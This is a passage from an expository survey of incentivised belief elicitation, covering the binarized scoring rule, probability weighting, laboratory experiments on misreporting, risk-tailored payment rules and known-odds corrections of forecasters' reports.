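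The binarized rule can also fail if losers receive a consolation prize. Hossain and Okui consider a simplified form of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 prospect theory, which weights each outcome according to its own probability, regardless of its rank. Suppose an agent values winning at 100 and a consolation payment at 90, and gives a probability of one half a weight of 0.45. She values an even chance of the two at 0.45 × 100 + 0.45 × 90, or about 86. She would therefore rather take the consolation payment for certain, even though the gamble could not leave her worse off. Hossain and Okui prove that the binarized rule still works for such agents if losing brings them no positive value, so the employer should pay losers nothing or charge them a penalty. In their experiment, losers forfeited 200 yen.

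The other condition is that the agent has no stake of her own in the event. Suppose the forecaster also runs an ice-cream stall, and rain leaves her so short of money that the prize is worth twice as much to her on a wet day. Under the binarized rule, she should double her reported odds of rain from 3 to 1 (75%) to 6 to 1 (86%). Someone with no stall who believes the chance of rain is 86% would report the same number. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, explains that this problem affects nearly every incentivised method, because choices among bets can't separate a belief from the value of money in each outcome.

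Tsakas offers a partial remedy for events that the investigator can influence. Suppose a party supporter has reported a probability that her candidate will win an election. The investigator then lets her choose between two coin tosses. The first yields either both the prize and a donation to the candidate's campaign, or neither. The second yields either the prize or the donation. Both tosses give her the same chance of the prize and the same chance of the donation, so she has reason to prefer the first only if the prize is worth more to her when the candidate wins. In that case her report was too high, whereas if she prefers the second, it was too low. The test shows the direction of the error but not its size.

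### What fixed payments can reveal

Nicolas Lambert showed in 2011 that it is hard to avoid using a random draw when paying an expert. As Liu and Saona summarise his result, payments that depend only on the report and the outcome can generally reveal no more than whether the event is more likely than not, if they have to work for a broad class of agents whose risk attitudes are unknown.

Liu and Saona prove a version of this for agents with exponential utility. They assume that a rule that pays money makes honesty a best choice for every degree of risk aversion, and they consider reports strictly between 0% and 100%.

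- An agent with extreme risk aversion looks only at the worse of the two payments. If some report had a better worst payment than the others, she would choose it whatever she believed. So all reports must have the same worst payment, say $20.
- If two reports both pay $20 in dry weather, they must also pay the same in rain. Otherwise everyone would prefer the one that pays more.
- At most two schedules are left: $20 in dry weather with more in rain, or $20 in rain with more in dry weather. (There may also be just one schedule, which ignores the report.)
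- For agents with very high risk aversion, the choice between the two schedules turns at a belief of one half. Honesty has to be best for less cautious agents too, and they turn at the same point only if the two higher payments are equal.

The employer is left with a choice between two bets of equal size, one on rain and one on dry weather. This choice has the same weakness as the linear rule, because beliefs of 55% and 95% lead to the same payments.

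A random device helps by supplying other events to compare with rain. The forecaster can choose between a bet that pays $100 if it rains and a ticket with a 70% chance of paying $100. Both prizes are the same, so her utility for money doesn't affect her choice. If she prefers the bet on rain to a 70% ticket, but prefers an 80% ticket to the bet, then the chance at which she would be indifferent lies between 70% and 80%. Karni's procedure obtains all these comparisons from a single report.

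### When the two stages stay separate

All the proofs about the binarized rule rely on P, the overall chance of winning. The forecaster faces two uncertainties, first the weather and then the draw, and she must multiply and add their probabilities to find P. Decision theorists say that an agent *reduces* a two-stage gamble if she treats it as equivalent to the one-stage gamble with the same overall chances. Healy shows that an investigator can count on the binarized quadratic rule, in all its rescaled versions, only if the agent reduces the gamble formed by the weather and the draw.

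Suppose she weights each stage separately. She first values the draw that follows each kind of weather, turning its chance of winning into a decision weight. She then combines the two values, giving rain a weight of w(p) because for reports above 50% rain brings the better draw:

value = w(p)·w(1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − w(p))·w(1 − r²)

With a belief of 0.75 and the Prelec weights, an honest report is worth 0.690 and a report of 0.87 is worth 0.700, the highest value available. She now exaggerates. Calculating the best report for other beliefs gives the following:

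| Belief | Quadratic rule in money, linear utility | Binarized rule, stages combined | Binarized rule, each stage weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

She exaggerates because w is steep near certainty. Reporting 0.87 instead of 0.75 raises her chance of winning in rain from 94% to 98% and lowers it in dry weather from 44% to 24%. The small gain near certainty adds 0.09 to the decision weight of winning, while the much larger loss in the middle of the scale removes only 0.13. Since she also gives rain the greater weight, she prefers to report 0.87, although this lowers her actual chance of winning by about 1.4 percentage points.

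Weighting at the two stages has opposing effects, so if she does not combine the stages into a single probability, her report can move in either direction, depending on where she applies the weights. If she weighted only the weather, she would report 0.64, as she does under the money rule. If she weighted only the draw, she would report about 0.94. The flat region also returns, with someone who believes rain is 55% likely again doing best by stating 50%, because the decision weight on rain is below one half.

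Karni's procedure can avoid the problem if the investigator presents it as a list. Each row offers a choice between the bet on rain and a ticket with a stated chance of winning, from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. The forecaster says where she would switch from the bet to the ticket, and the investigator picks one row at random and pays according to her choice in that row. If she thinks the chance of rain is 75%, she compares w(0.75) with w(k) in the row whose ticket has chance k, so she switches at 75% whatever the shape of w. She never has to combine the chance of rain with the chances in a draw. Healy shows that honesty is best as long as she respects *statewise dominance*, a weaker requirement than reduction. Here it means that she doesn't accept a worse option in some rows when she gains nothing in the others.

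The list is closely related to the binarized rule. Healy derives it from a proper scoring rule by splitting the rule's chances of winning into rows. Its incentives are half as strong as those of the binarized quadratic rule, as the example of reporting 61% showed. Its advantage depends on the respondent treating each row as a separate choice. If she treats the whole list as one gamble, she again has to combine stages.

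### Early comparisons

Most evidence suggests that people don't treat a two-stage gamble as equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall odds. Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink found in 1999 that paying participants in lottery tickets did not make them act as if risk-neutral, and that tickets were worse at this than money. Hossain and Okui ran their experiment partly to see whether the binarized rule had the same problem.

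In one experiment, 153 students at Hokkaido University saw the composition of an urn of 100 coloured balls, so the correct probability of each colour was known. After ten practice rounds, each student reported the probability of a colour once under the binarized rule and once under the quadratic rule. An honest report had the same expected earnings under both rules. Reports were closer to the true probability under the binarized rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found the same result in a close repeat of the experiment in which each participant saw only one of the rules.

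This shows that the binarized rule can improve on the quadratic one. It doesn't show that the incentives make people honest, since both rules might be worse than no explained incentive. Earlier evidence on that question is mixed. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson cite three comparisons, including one by Trautmann and van de Kuilen from 2015, as evidence that paid elicitation does better than unpaid. But in a 2004 experiment by Offerman and Sonnemans, which Healy's survey includes, the quadratic rule performed the same as a flat fee.

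### When participants learn their incentives

*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) proposed a test of whether a method's incentives encourage honesty. If they do, people should report more honestly when they are told more about the incentives.

The participants, students at the University of Pittsburgh, saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the chance that the computer had selected the red one: 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. In each of ten rounds, they first stated that chance, which only required repeating the number on the screen. They then drew balls and updated their estimates. The binarized quadratic rule determined their chance of winning an $8 prize, and everyone read that the most accurate guess would give them the largest chance of winning. The groups, of about 60 people each, differed in what else they knew.

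One group also saw the chance of winning under each urn for any report they considered. A second group had this information and a calculator that combined the two chances into one. A third group saw none of these figures. A fourth started without them, but after each round its members learned the chance of winning that their reports had earned. Danz and colleagues call any report that differs from the stated chance false. The last three columns exclude rounds in which the stated chance was 50%.

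| What participants knew | False reports, all rounds | False reports, stated chance not 50% | Of which towards 50% | Of which towards nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| The same, with a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Feedback only, first two rounds | 21.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
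| Feedback only, last two rounds | 34.1% | 40.5% | 8.7% | 27.5% |

The figures in the last two columns are shares of all reports in those rounds, and the remaining false reports were on the wrong side of 50%. Showing people their incentives more than doubled the rate of false reports when the stated chance wasn't 50%. Confusion about the question is unlikely to explain this, because the group that didn't see their chances of winning answered the same question, and half of them reported correctly in every round, compared with only 15% of the group that did see them. Measured risk aversion didn't predict who misreported.

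One of the participants who explained their answers afterwards kept initial answers at 50% because "you get a 75% chance of getting the $8 anyways". The payment schedule makes such caution tempting. When the likelier urn has a stated chance of 80%, lowering the report from 80% to 70% raises the chance of winning under the less likely urn from 36% to 51% and lowers it by only five points under the likelier one. The overall chance of winning falls only from 84% to 83%.

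Danz and colleagues use the differences between groups, including the group with the calculator, to attribute about 38% of the false reports to the task itself, roughly 25% to a failure to combine the stages, and the remaining 37% to other features of the incentives. These shares are rough because the calculator shows the overall chance only to people who use it and trust it, and it reduced errors mainly among people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking.

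In a further treatment, Danz and colleagues had participants choose directly from the pairs of lotteries that the binarized rule offers, with a fixed probability for the red event, instead of asking about their beliefs. Most participants failed to choose the pair with the highest chance of winning, and their choices tended towards the pairs that correspond to reports near 50%. So the menu of lotteries pulls choices towards the centre even when nobody asks for a probability.

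The bias can change a study's conclusion. In 2007 Niederle and Vesterlund found that men chose to compete in tournaments more often than women did, and that men's greater overconfidence helped explain the difference. Danz and colleagues repeated the study with the binarized rule and found the same gap in confidence when participants saw no figures on the incentives. When participants saw the figures, the confidence gap disappeared and confidence no longer helped explain who competed, although men still entered the tournament more often.

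### The bias goes the wrong way for the two-stage model

An agent who applies the Prelec weights to each stage should report 82% and 91% for stated chances of 70% and 80%, and by symmetry 18% and 9% for stated chances of 30% and 20%. The participants who saw their incentives mostly erred in the opposite direction. In the table, 28.3% of their reports shift towards 50% and 17.2% towards the nearer extreme. The share that shifted towards the nearer extreme was only about six points higher than in the group that saw no figures, a difference that Danz and colleagues didn't find significant.

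The main result therefore counts against this particular two-stage model as a description of the average participant. It doesn't show that people combine the stages correctly, and the calculator's effect suggests that some don't. Someone would also shift their report towards 50% if they applied decision weights to the urns' probabilities but took the chances of winning at face value, or if they disliked having a poor chance of winning under either urn.

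In the feedback group, when the stated chance wasn't 50%, 27.5% of reports had moved towards the nearer extreme by the last two rounds and only 8.7% towards the centre. The two-stage model predicts movement towards the extremes, but Danz and colleagues interpret the group's results as growing centre bias, because false reports became more common in these cases. The shares are imprecise because they come from two rounds with 60 people, and the feedback offers a simpler explanation than the model does. After each round, participants saw only the chance they had earned under the selected urn, which was usually the likelier one. A more extreme report always earns more when the likelier urn is selected, so participants may have learned to exaggerate even if they didn't weight probabilities.

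### Whether to explain the incentives

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, say that the incentives of the most popular elicitation methods discourage truthful reports. Karni's procedure may have the same fault. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, tested a random-number procedure of the same type and found more false reports when participants learned its incentives, which Sun attributes to misunderstanding. This result might tempt an investigator not to explain the incentives.

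Healy disputes the finding. He and John Kagel looked for deliberate misreporting by having people answer in pairs and reading their chat. Each participant answered eleven questions alone and eleven with a partner. Of the participants, 122 saw only the list, another 122 saw only the binarized rule, and the other 63 saw no details of the incentives.

When asked about a draw with a 60% chance of red, 91.7% of participants working alone answered correctly with the list, 96.6% with the binarized rule and 92.1% with no details. For a 50% chance, the figures were 91.5%, 84.8% and 93.7%. About ten pairs using the binarized rule and one using the list tried out different reports to see what they would earn, but hardly anyone in either group discussed stating a number they didn't believe. Most of the experimenting was on questions where participants had little idea of the answer, such as the capital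 of Australia.

These easy questions are a weak test of the Pittsburgh result, which appeared at stated chances of 20%, 30%, 70% and 80%. A pull towards 50% would not change reports when the stated chance is 50%, and could change them only slightly when it is 60%. Healy raises the choice of probabilities as one possible reason for the difference. Another is that the Pittsburgh participants marked their reports on a slider, which may have invited inexact answers, whereas his participants typed a number. He and Kagel then ran a follow-up with 502 online participants, and he concludes that the original finding does not replicate. The follow-up also changed the population, the illustrations, the calculator and the scale of the payments, so it shows that the effect is not robust to such changes, but not which of them matters.

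Healy also tested the linear rule, under which a participant who thinks an event is more likely than not should report 100%. In preliminary data from just over 30 people, only one mentioned this in the chat, and the partner dismissed it. People working alone reported 0 or 100 slightly more often than under the other methods, and Healy found no difference among pairs. Healy remarks that he can't get people to lie. But if participants stay honest when a rule rewards exaggeration, their honesty under the binarized rule is poor evidence that its incentives are working, because they may simply be answering the question regardless of the incentives.

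The choice of method depends on how long respondents will use it. In a single session, telling participants that honesty is best and offering the formula on request produced the most accurate reports in Pittsburgh, where only one of 60 participants asked for the formula. That approach gives up much of the binarized rule's theoretical advantage, since people who don't know the chances can't be responding to them. Its accuracy also fades as respondents learn the chances from feedback. The feedback group began with as few false reports as the group without figures, but within ten rounds its error rate had moved most of the way to that of the group shown everything. A professional forecaster paid every week will learn the schedule in the same way.

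Healy prefers to explain the mechanism in the instructions and leave the details off the decision screen. In the online follow-up, 95% of participants passed a comprehension test on the binarized rule when the details appeared only in the instructions, compared with 86% when they also appeared on the decision screen. For an expert who will give many forecasts, the theoretical case for the list is stronger, because she can check each row without multiplying any chances. Sun's result is a reason to test whether she understands the list before relying on it.

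## Adjusting the payments to a known risk attitude

The binarized rule pays the forecaster with a ticket whose chance of winning $100 equals her quadratic score. An employer who knows her utility function can skip the draw and pay her the amount of cash she finds as good as the ticket. This is the tailored rule, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1969. It takes a proper score R and pays U⁻¹(R), where U⁻¹ is the inverse of her utility function U. Her utility from that payment is U(U⁻¹(R)) = R, so the expected utility of each report equals its expected score, and she maximizes both by reporting honestly.

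With square-root utility the inverse is squaring, so each tailored payment is the square of the ordinary one, with both in hundreds of dollars. For a belief of 75% this gives:

| Report | Ordinary payment (rain / dry) | Expected utility | Tailored payment (rain / dry) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $75.00 / $75.00 | 0.866 | $56.25 / $56.25 | 0.750 |
| 69% | $90.39 / $52.39 | 0.894 | $81.70 / $27.45 | 0.809 |
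| 75% | $93.75 / $43.75 | 0.892 | $87.89 / $19.14 | 0.813 |
| 80% | $96.00 / $36.00 | 0.885 | $92.16 / $12.96 | 0.810 |

Tailoring the payments moves her best report from 69% to 75% by paying her more for taking a risk. Moving from 50% to an honest report raises her expected payment by about $14, compared with $6 under the ordinary rule. The difference makes up for the wider gap between her payments on a wet day and a dry one.

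Adding a fixed fee or rescaling the payments can make the rule fail, depending on the utility function. For someone with square-root utility, rescaling still changes nothing, but a fixed fee of $100 does if she thinks of the fee and the score as one sum. Her utility is closer to linear at higher amounts, so the squared payments overcompensate and her best report is 100%. Under exponential utility, the fee does no harm, but rescaling the payments requires a new rule.

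The employer also has to measure U separately from the forecaster's decision weights. Suppose the employer asks how much cash she would accept for each ticket and then pays those amounts. Her answers reflect her weighting function as well as her utility, so she is in the same position as someone who weights both stages of the binarized rule separately. With the Prelec weights, she would report 87%.

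Carvalho suggests the tradeoff method, which Wakker and Deneffe published in 1996. Suppose a bet on a coin pays $25 for heads and $9 for tails. The investigator asks how much heads must pay to keep the bet equally good if the tails payment drops to $4. Say the answer is $38. The investigator then repeats the question with $38 as the starting payment for heads, and the answer is $55. Both increases compensate for the same loss on tails, under the same decision weights. So the step from $25 to $38 adds as much utility as the step from $38 to $55, whatever the weights are.

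### What tailoring leaves behind

For the forecaster with both square-root utility and Prelec weights, tailoring the payments raises the report only from 61% to 64%. Carvalho proves that, in general, a rank-dependent agent reports her decision weights once the payments cancel her utility function.

The argument is short. Since the utility of each tailored payment is simply the score R, the value of a report r above 50% is

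w(p)·R(r, rain) + (1 − w(p))·R(r, dry)

The two weights are positive and sum to one, so this is the expected score of a risk-neutral agent who believes the chance of rain is w(p). Because R is proper, such an agent reports w(p). Kothiyal and colleagues noted the result for linear utility. Carvalho extends it to any increasing utility function, any proper rule and any finite number of outcomes.

With more than two outcomes, the least likely one can have the largest relative error. Suppose the forecaster believes the chances are 60% for rain, 30% for cloud and 10% for snow. With the Prelec weights, the weight on rain is w(0.6), or 0.52. The weight on cloud is w(0.9) − w(0.6), or 0.27, and the weight on snow is the remaining 0.21. She therefore reports about twice the chance of snow that she believes, even though the employer has corrected perfectly for her utility.

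In Carvalho's example, the report also depends on whether the payments are gains or losses. The example uses the weighting functions that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, one for gains and one for losses. The agent believes that two outcomes have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8.

- When all scores are gains, the function applies to the better-paid outcome. That is the likelier one, and its weight is 0.607, so the agent reports (0.393, 0.607).
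- When all scores are losses, the function applies to the worse-paid outcome. That is the less likely one, and its weight is 0.257, so the agent reports (0.257, 0.743).

The report is off by 19 percentage points in the first case and by 6 in the second, even though the two scoring rules can be identical apart from a constant. Subtracting 1 from the quadratic score turns a reward between 0 and 1 into a penalty between 0 and 1, but does not change a risk-neutral agent's best report.

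Most of the difference between the two reports arises because one frame distorts the 80% and the other distorts the 20%, and the two weights, 0.607 and 0.257, sum to 0.86 instead of 1. If they summed to 1, both frames would produce the same report. Carvalho attributes the difference to gains and losses having different weighting functions, but this contributes very little. If the agent used the function for gains in both cases, the report under losses would be (0.261, 0.739), which is almost unchanged.

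The correction also depends on the choice of theory. Michael Birnbaum's rank-affected multiplicative weights model is a rival to rank-dependent utility. Carvalho's version raises each probability to the power 0.7, doubles the result for the worse outcome, and rescales the results to sum to one. For the same belief of 80%, it predicts a report of (0.431, 0.569). An investigator who corrected the 57% with the Tversky–Kahneman function for gains would infer a belief of about 75%. Investigators can recover beliefs from reported weights, but only after measuring the weights and choosing a model of them.

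### Shrinking the losses

Offerman and Palley count a payment as a loss if it is less than the agent expected, and λ measures how loss-averse she is. Their remedy adjusts the size of the losses and leaves utility curves unchanged.

The rule treats the certain payment from a report of 50% as zero. For a report r above 50%, it pays

- 1 − 4(1 − r)² if the event happens
- (1 − 4r²)/L if it does not

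and the mirror image for reports below 50%. With L = 1 this is a rescaled quadratic rule. For the agent with a λ of 2.4 and a belief of 70%, who does best by reporting 50% under the ordinary rule, setting L = 2.4 shrinks the possible loss from an honest report from 0.96 to 0.40. The honest report is now worth 0.11, a report of 60% is worth 0.08, and the certain payment is still worth 0. If loss aversion is the only distortion, setting L equal to λ makes honesty optimal at every belief.

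Offerman and Palley wanted one value of L that an experimenter could use without measuring anybody. They averaged published estimates, which gave a λ of about 2.4, an exponent α of 0.8 for the curvature of gains and losses, and slightly different weighting functions for the two. An even chance gets a weight of 0.52 when it leads to a loss and 0.44 when it leads to a gain. The value of L that closes the flat region is then

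L = (λ × 0.52/0.44)^(1/α) ≈ 3.7

The published estimates come from models with a fixed reference point, not from the model Offerman and Palley use, so 3.7 was an informed guess that needed testing.

The experiment involved 183 students at the University of Amsterdam, in four treatments. In each of 20 rounds, a student stated the probability that a random whole number between 0 and 100 would be no higher than some limit, such as 45. The limit determined the correct answer. Students received no feedback between rounds, and the computer picked one round for payment. A report of 50% always earned €12. Without an adjustment, the other payments ran from €3 to €15. With L = 3.7, the worst payment was about €9.60.

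| | No adjustment | L = 1.5 | L = 3.7 | Individual L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 45 | 42 | 46 | 50 |
| Mean absolute error (points) | 12.9 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 9.4 |
| Average pull towards 50% (points) | 12.0 | 5.7 | −1.0 | 3.9 |
| Reports of exactly 50% | 39.8% | 23.5% | 10.1% | 16.0% |
| The same, when the truth was about 45% or 55% | 62.2% | 39.3% | 22.8% | 24.0% |
| Rank correlation with the truth | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

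If the students had reported honestly, they would have reported 50% in one round out of twenty. Without an adjustment they did so in eight rounds, or 40%, compared with 15.3% in the earlier experiment by Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues. The Prelec weights predict three rounds, and loss aversion with a λ of 2.4 predicts ten. These students seem more averse to losses than the earlier ones, although 50% may also have attracted them because its €12 payment was certain and a round number.

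The adjustment with L = 3.7 removed almost all of the average bias. Most of the gain in accuracy had already come with L = 1.5, though, and the difference in error between the two values is not statistically significant. An average error of nearly 8 points also remains. With L = 3.7, some students shaded their reports and others exaggerated, and these errors cancelled out in the average. They should still concern anyone who relies on one expert, though they may not matter to someone who polls a large group.

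The rule's success is weaker evidence that loss aversion explains why it works. A higher L makes every report other than 50% more attractive, so it counteracts a pull towards 50% whatever the cause. But the cause affects how well a single factor can correct reports across different beliefs. For a forecaster with linear utility and Prelec weights, a factor of about 1.7 would make honesty optimal at a belief of 75%, but she would then report 62% for a belief of 55% and 87% for a belief of 90%.

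### Why individual adjustment gained nothing

In the fourth treatment, each student first chose one of twelve coin tosses. The riskiest paid €24.25 for heads and €3 for tails, and the safest paid €8.93 either way. Offerman and Palley inferred the student's λ from this choice and set L equal to it. The average error was slightly higher with this personal adjustment than with the same adjustment for everyone (9.4 points compared with 7.9). This is the opposite of what one would expect, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

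Offerman and Palley suggest that a single choice measures loss aversion too imprecisely. That is plausible, but more choices might not have solved the problem. A common way of estimating λ is to have people accept or reject a series of 50-50 gambles with a possible loss. Walasek and Stewart found that this method cannot recover λ reliably even from thousands of choices per person. The Amsterdam students picked from a menu, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it is a reason for caution about treating an individual's λ as known.

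The comparison also mixed the effect of personalizing the correction with the effect of weakening it. Offerman and Palley assumed no curvature and no probability weighting when they turned a coin toss into a λ, whereas the common value of 3.7 allows for both. The fifty students' adjustments average only 2.9, so the individual group received a weaker correction. The remaining pull of 3.9 points lies between those for L = 1.5 and L = 3.7, as one would expect from the strength of the correction alone. A fairer test would have scaled the individual values up to average 3.7.

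People differ in how loss averse they are. Seven of the fifty students chose the boldest toss, which implies little or no loss aversion. The differences may be larger outside the laboratory. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, used real payments to measure loss aversion in three representative surveys of the US population, with 3,000 people in total. About half were loss tolerant, meaning they accepted gambles with a possible loss and a negative expected value. Earlier studies, mostly of students, had classed 70–90% of participants as loss averse. An L of 3.7 suits the Amsterdam students on average, but it would shift many other people's reports in the wrong direction.

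### Paying for research as well as honesty

Tailoring for exponential utility, U(x) = −e^(−θx), takes a logarithm instead of a square. If R is a proper score between 0 and 1, the payment is

−(1/θ) × ln(1 − (1 − e^(−θ))R)

With θ = 1 and the quadratic score, an honest report of 75% pays $90 in rain and $32 in dry weather, while a report of 50% pays $64 either way. The forecaster finds the honest report as good as a certain $72, so she prefers it to reporting 50%.

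Liu and Saona describe all the proper rules for such an agent. They replace each payment s with e^(−θs), which falls as the payment rises, so the agent wants to minimize its expected value. This turns Savage's picture upside down. Each report still corresponds to a straight line, but the lines now touch a dome from above instead of a bowl from below, and the agent picks the line that is lowest at her own belief. Any positive dome-shaped curve produces a proper rule, so there are infinitely many, and Liu and Saona look for the one that gives the agent the most reason to find something out.

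An honest report is of little use if the expert hasn't researched the question. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% chance that a project will succeed, and can pay for research that is equally likely to move her belief to 75% or 25%. All payments to her must lie between $0 and $100. If she is risk-neutral and faces the quadratic rule, the research raises her expected payment from $75 to $81.25, so she will do it only if it costs less than $6.25. An alternative is to offer two bets, where a report above 50% pays $100 if the project succeeds and a report below 50% pays $100 if it fails. Research then raises her chance of winning the $100 from 50% to 75%, so it is worth $25 to her. With θ = 1, the research is worth about $8 to her under the tailored quadratic rule and $26 under the two bets.

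Liu and Saona prove that when there are two outcomes, the best rule always has this form, with one bet for every report below the analyst's starting belief and another for every report above it. Without research, she finds the two bets equally good. Any news makes her prefer one of them, which is why the rule rewards research so well. The size of the bets depends only on her starting belief and θ, not on how informative the research is.

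If the starting belief is 25%, for example, the bet on failure pays $100 or nothing. The bet on success pays $100 if the project succeeds and a consolation payment if it fails. Without that payment, the analyst would prefer the bet on failure. The consolation payment is $67 for a risk-neutral analyst, $55 for θ = 1 and $43 for θ = 2. More cautious analysts need a smaller payment because they value the protection more.

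Greater risk aversion can make the analyst more willing to do research, up to a point. In the example with a starting belief of 50%, the value of research rises from $25 under risk neutrality to about $26 when θ is near 1. It then falls to about $14 at θ = 5 and approaches zero as θ grows without limit.

This rule does not reveal the analyst's exact probability, because analysts who believe 76% and 99% choose the same bet, as under the linear rule. Liu and Saona leave for further work rules under which the honest report is the only best one. For a risk-neutral analyst, a simple compromise is to average the two bets with the quadratic rule, since any weighted average of proper rules is proper. Giving the two bets 90% of the weight and the quadratic rule 10% produces a single best report and still makes the research worth about $23. However, the incentive to report the exact number on the right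 side of 50% is then only a tenth of the quadratic rule's, which was already weak.

The payments can also depend on what the employer wants to know. In *Tailored scoring rules for probabilities*, Johnstone, Jose and Winkler (2011) use "tailored" in a wider sense. They fit the rule to the decision that depends on the forecast and to the decision-maker's utility function, so that the expert earns more when her forecast is more useful. The contractor who covers his site when the chance of rain exceeds 70% needs to know whether the chance is 65% or 75%, but he would leave the site uncovered at either 10% or 20%.

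### When the assumed risk attitude is wrong

Adjusting the payments for risk aversion that the agent doesn't have makes her exaggerate. If a risk-neutral forecaster with belief p is paid under the rule for square-root utility, her best report is 3p − 1, capped to stay between 0 and 1. She reports 65% when she believes 55%, 80% when she believes 60%, and 100% whenever her belief is above two thirds.

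Exponential utility lets us compare the effects of overestimating and underestimating the forecaster's θ. The table gives the best report for a belief of 75% when the employer builds the rule for one value of θ and the forecaster has another.

| Forecaster's actual θ | Ordinary quadratic rule | Rule built for θ = 1 | Rule built for θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 75% | 87% | 95% |
| 1 | 68% | 75% | 87% |
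| 2 | 64% | 67% | 75% |

In these cases an unnecessary correction causes a larger error than a missing one. Ignoring a θ of 2 causes an error of 11 points, while correcting for a θ of 2 that the forecaster doesn't have causes one of 20. The gap is wider for square-root utility, where the errors are 6 and 25 points. An employer with only a vague idea of the forecaster's risk attitude should therefore correct by less than the best guess suggests.

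Attributing a distortion to utility when it comes from decision weights has a similar effect. If a forecaster with linear utility and Prelec weights reports 64%, and the employer attributes this to curved utility and adjusts the payments for a square-root utility function, the forecaster will then report 92%.

The other adjusted rules err in the same direction. With L = 3.7, Offerman and Palley's rule multiplies a risk-neutral agent's odds by 3.7. She reports 79% when she believes 51%, and never reports a probability between 21% and 79%. Under Liu and Saona's two bets, a wrong θ changes the belief at which the analyst switches from one bet to the other. If the starting belief is 25% and the rule is built for θ = 1, a risk-neutral analyst bets on success only when her belief exceeds 31%, while an analyst with θ = 2 does so when her belief exceeds 19%.

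An employer who knows nothing about the forecaster's utility can choose a rule that nonlinear utility affects less. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* recommends the logarithmic rule because nonlinear utility affects it least in many situations. This advantage depends on the utility function and the stakes. With exponential utility, θ = 1 and payments in hundreds of dollars, a forecaster who believes 75% reports 63% under the logarithmic rule, which is five points further from that belief than the report under the quadratic rule. Halving the logarithmic payments makes the two reports about equal.

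## Measuring the distortion with known odds and correcting the report

An employer who cannot measure the forecaster's utility and decision weights well enough to adjust her payments can keep the ordinary quadratic rule and correct her reports afterwards. The known-odds correction, which Offerman and colleagues published in 2009 as the "risk correction", uses events whose chances everyone knows, such as rolls of dice. If the forecaster reports 61% for a dice outcome that has a 75% chance, the employer can correct her report of 61% for rain tomorrow to 75%.

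### Reading a report back

The procedure needs one set of dice questions for each person:

1. The investigator asks for reports on events with known chances of 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%, and pays by the same scoring rule as for the real questions. Plotting the reports against the chances gives that person's curve.
2. The person reports a probability r for the event of interest.
3. The investigator finds the known chance at which the curve reaches r. That chance is the corrected report.

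The investigator can correct a report without measuring the forecaster's utility or decision weights. The decision weight implied by a report depends on the report and her utility function, but not on the event. If she reports 61% both for rain and for the 75% dice roll, the two events must therefore have the same decision weight, whatever her utility function is. The dice roll's weight is w(0.75), so rain's is too, and 75% is her matching probability for rain. As Wakker and colleagues point out, the investigator gets this probability without searching for the lottery ticket that she considers exactly as good as a bet on rain.

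Wakker and colleagues illustrate the correction with one participant, subject 25. This person reported a 75% chance that the share price of CSM, a company dealing in sugar and bakery ingredients, would end up within a certain range. Subject 25 had also reported 75% for a known chance of 70%, so the corrected report is 70%.

This correction lowers the report of 75%, although most of the theory predicts that people shade their reports towards 50%, which would call for raising it. An investigator who assumed square-root utility and Prelec weights would have corrected the same report to a belief of 92%. The 5-point gap comes from a single dice question and could be noise, but the example still shows why it is risky to apply an average person's correction to an individual.

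### A first trial with coins

Sonnemans and Offerman had already tried a shorter version on 21 students in 2001. Each student watched sets of twenty coin tosses and stated the probability that the coin was false. Half of the coins were false, and a false coin repeated its previous outcome 70% of the time.

The students then made nine choices with known odds of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. For each choice they picked one of 21 pairs of payments, which the quadratic rule assigns to reports of 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%. The sheets listed the payments but not the corresponding reports, so students could not simply copy the known odds into their answers.

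Sonnemans and Offerman joined the nine points with straight lines. One student's choices corresponded to a report of 62.5% for a known chance of 60%, and 77.5% for a known chance of 70%. The half points come from averaging two versions of the same choice. A report of 70% lies halfway between these two reports, so they took it to mean a belief of 65%. Where a curve had a flat stretch, they used its midpoint. They dropped three students whose curves sloped downward at any point, because one report on such a curve can correspond to several beliefs.

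The correction moved 79% of the reports by five points or less, and the average change was 3.6 points. On average the students put the chance of a false coin at 60.8%, although the tosses justified only 45.9%, and the correction lowered their average only to 60.3%. The payment rule therefore explains almost none of their error. They saw streaks in the tosses where there were none, and correcting for the effect of payments on reports does not fix that mistake.

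### Share prices and dice

The 2009 experiment tested the correction on 93 students in Amsterdam, using real share prices from the city's stock exchange. For each question, a student saw a graph of one share's price from January to June of an unnamed year and judged the probability that the price on 31 December would fall in a marked range. Wakker and colleagues report 72 of these questions, but students were told in the instructions that there would be 100. That total would fit three questions on each of the 32 shares in one of the lecture's charts, plus four practice questions.

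Participants then answered twenty questions about a roll of two ten-sided dice, which together gave a number from 1 to 100. One question concerned the statement that the number would lie between 1 and 25.

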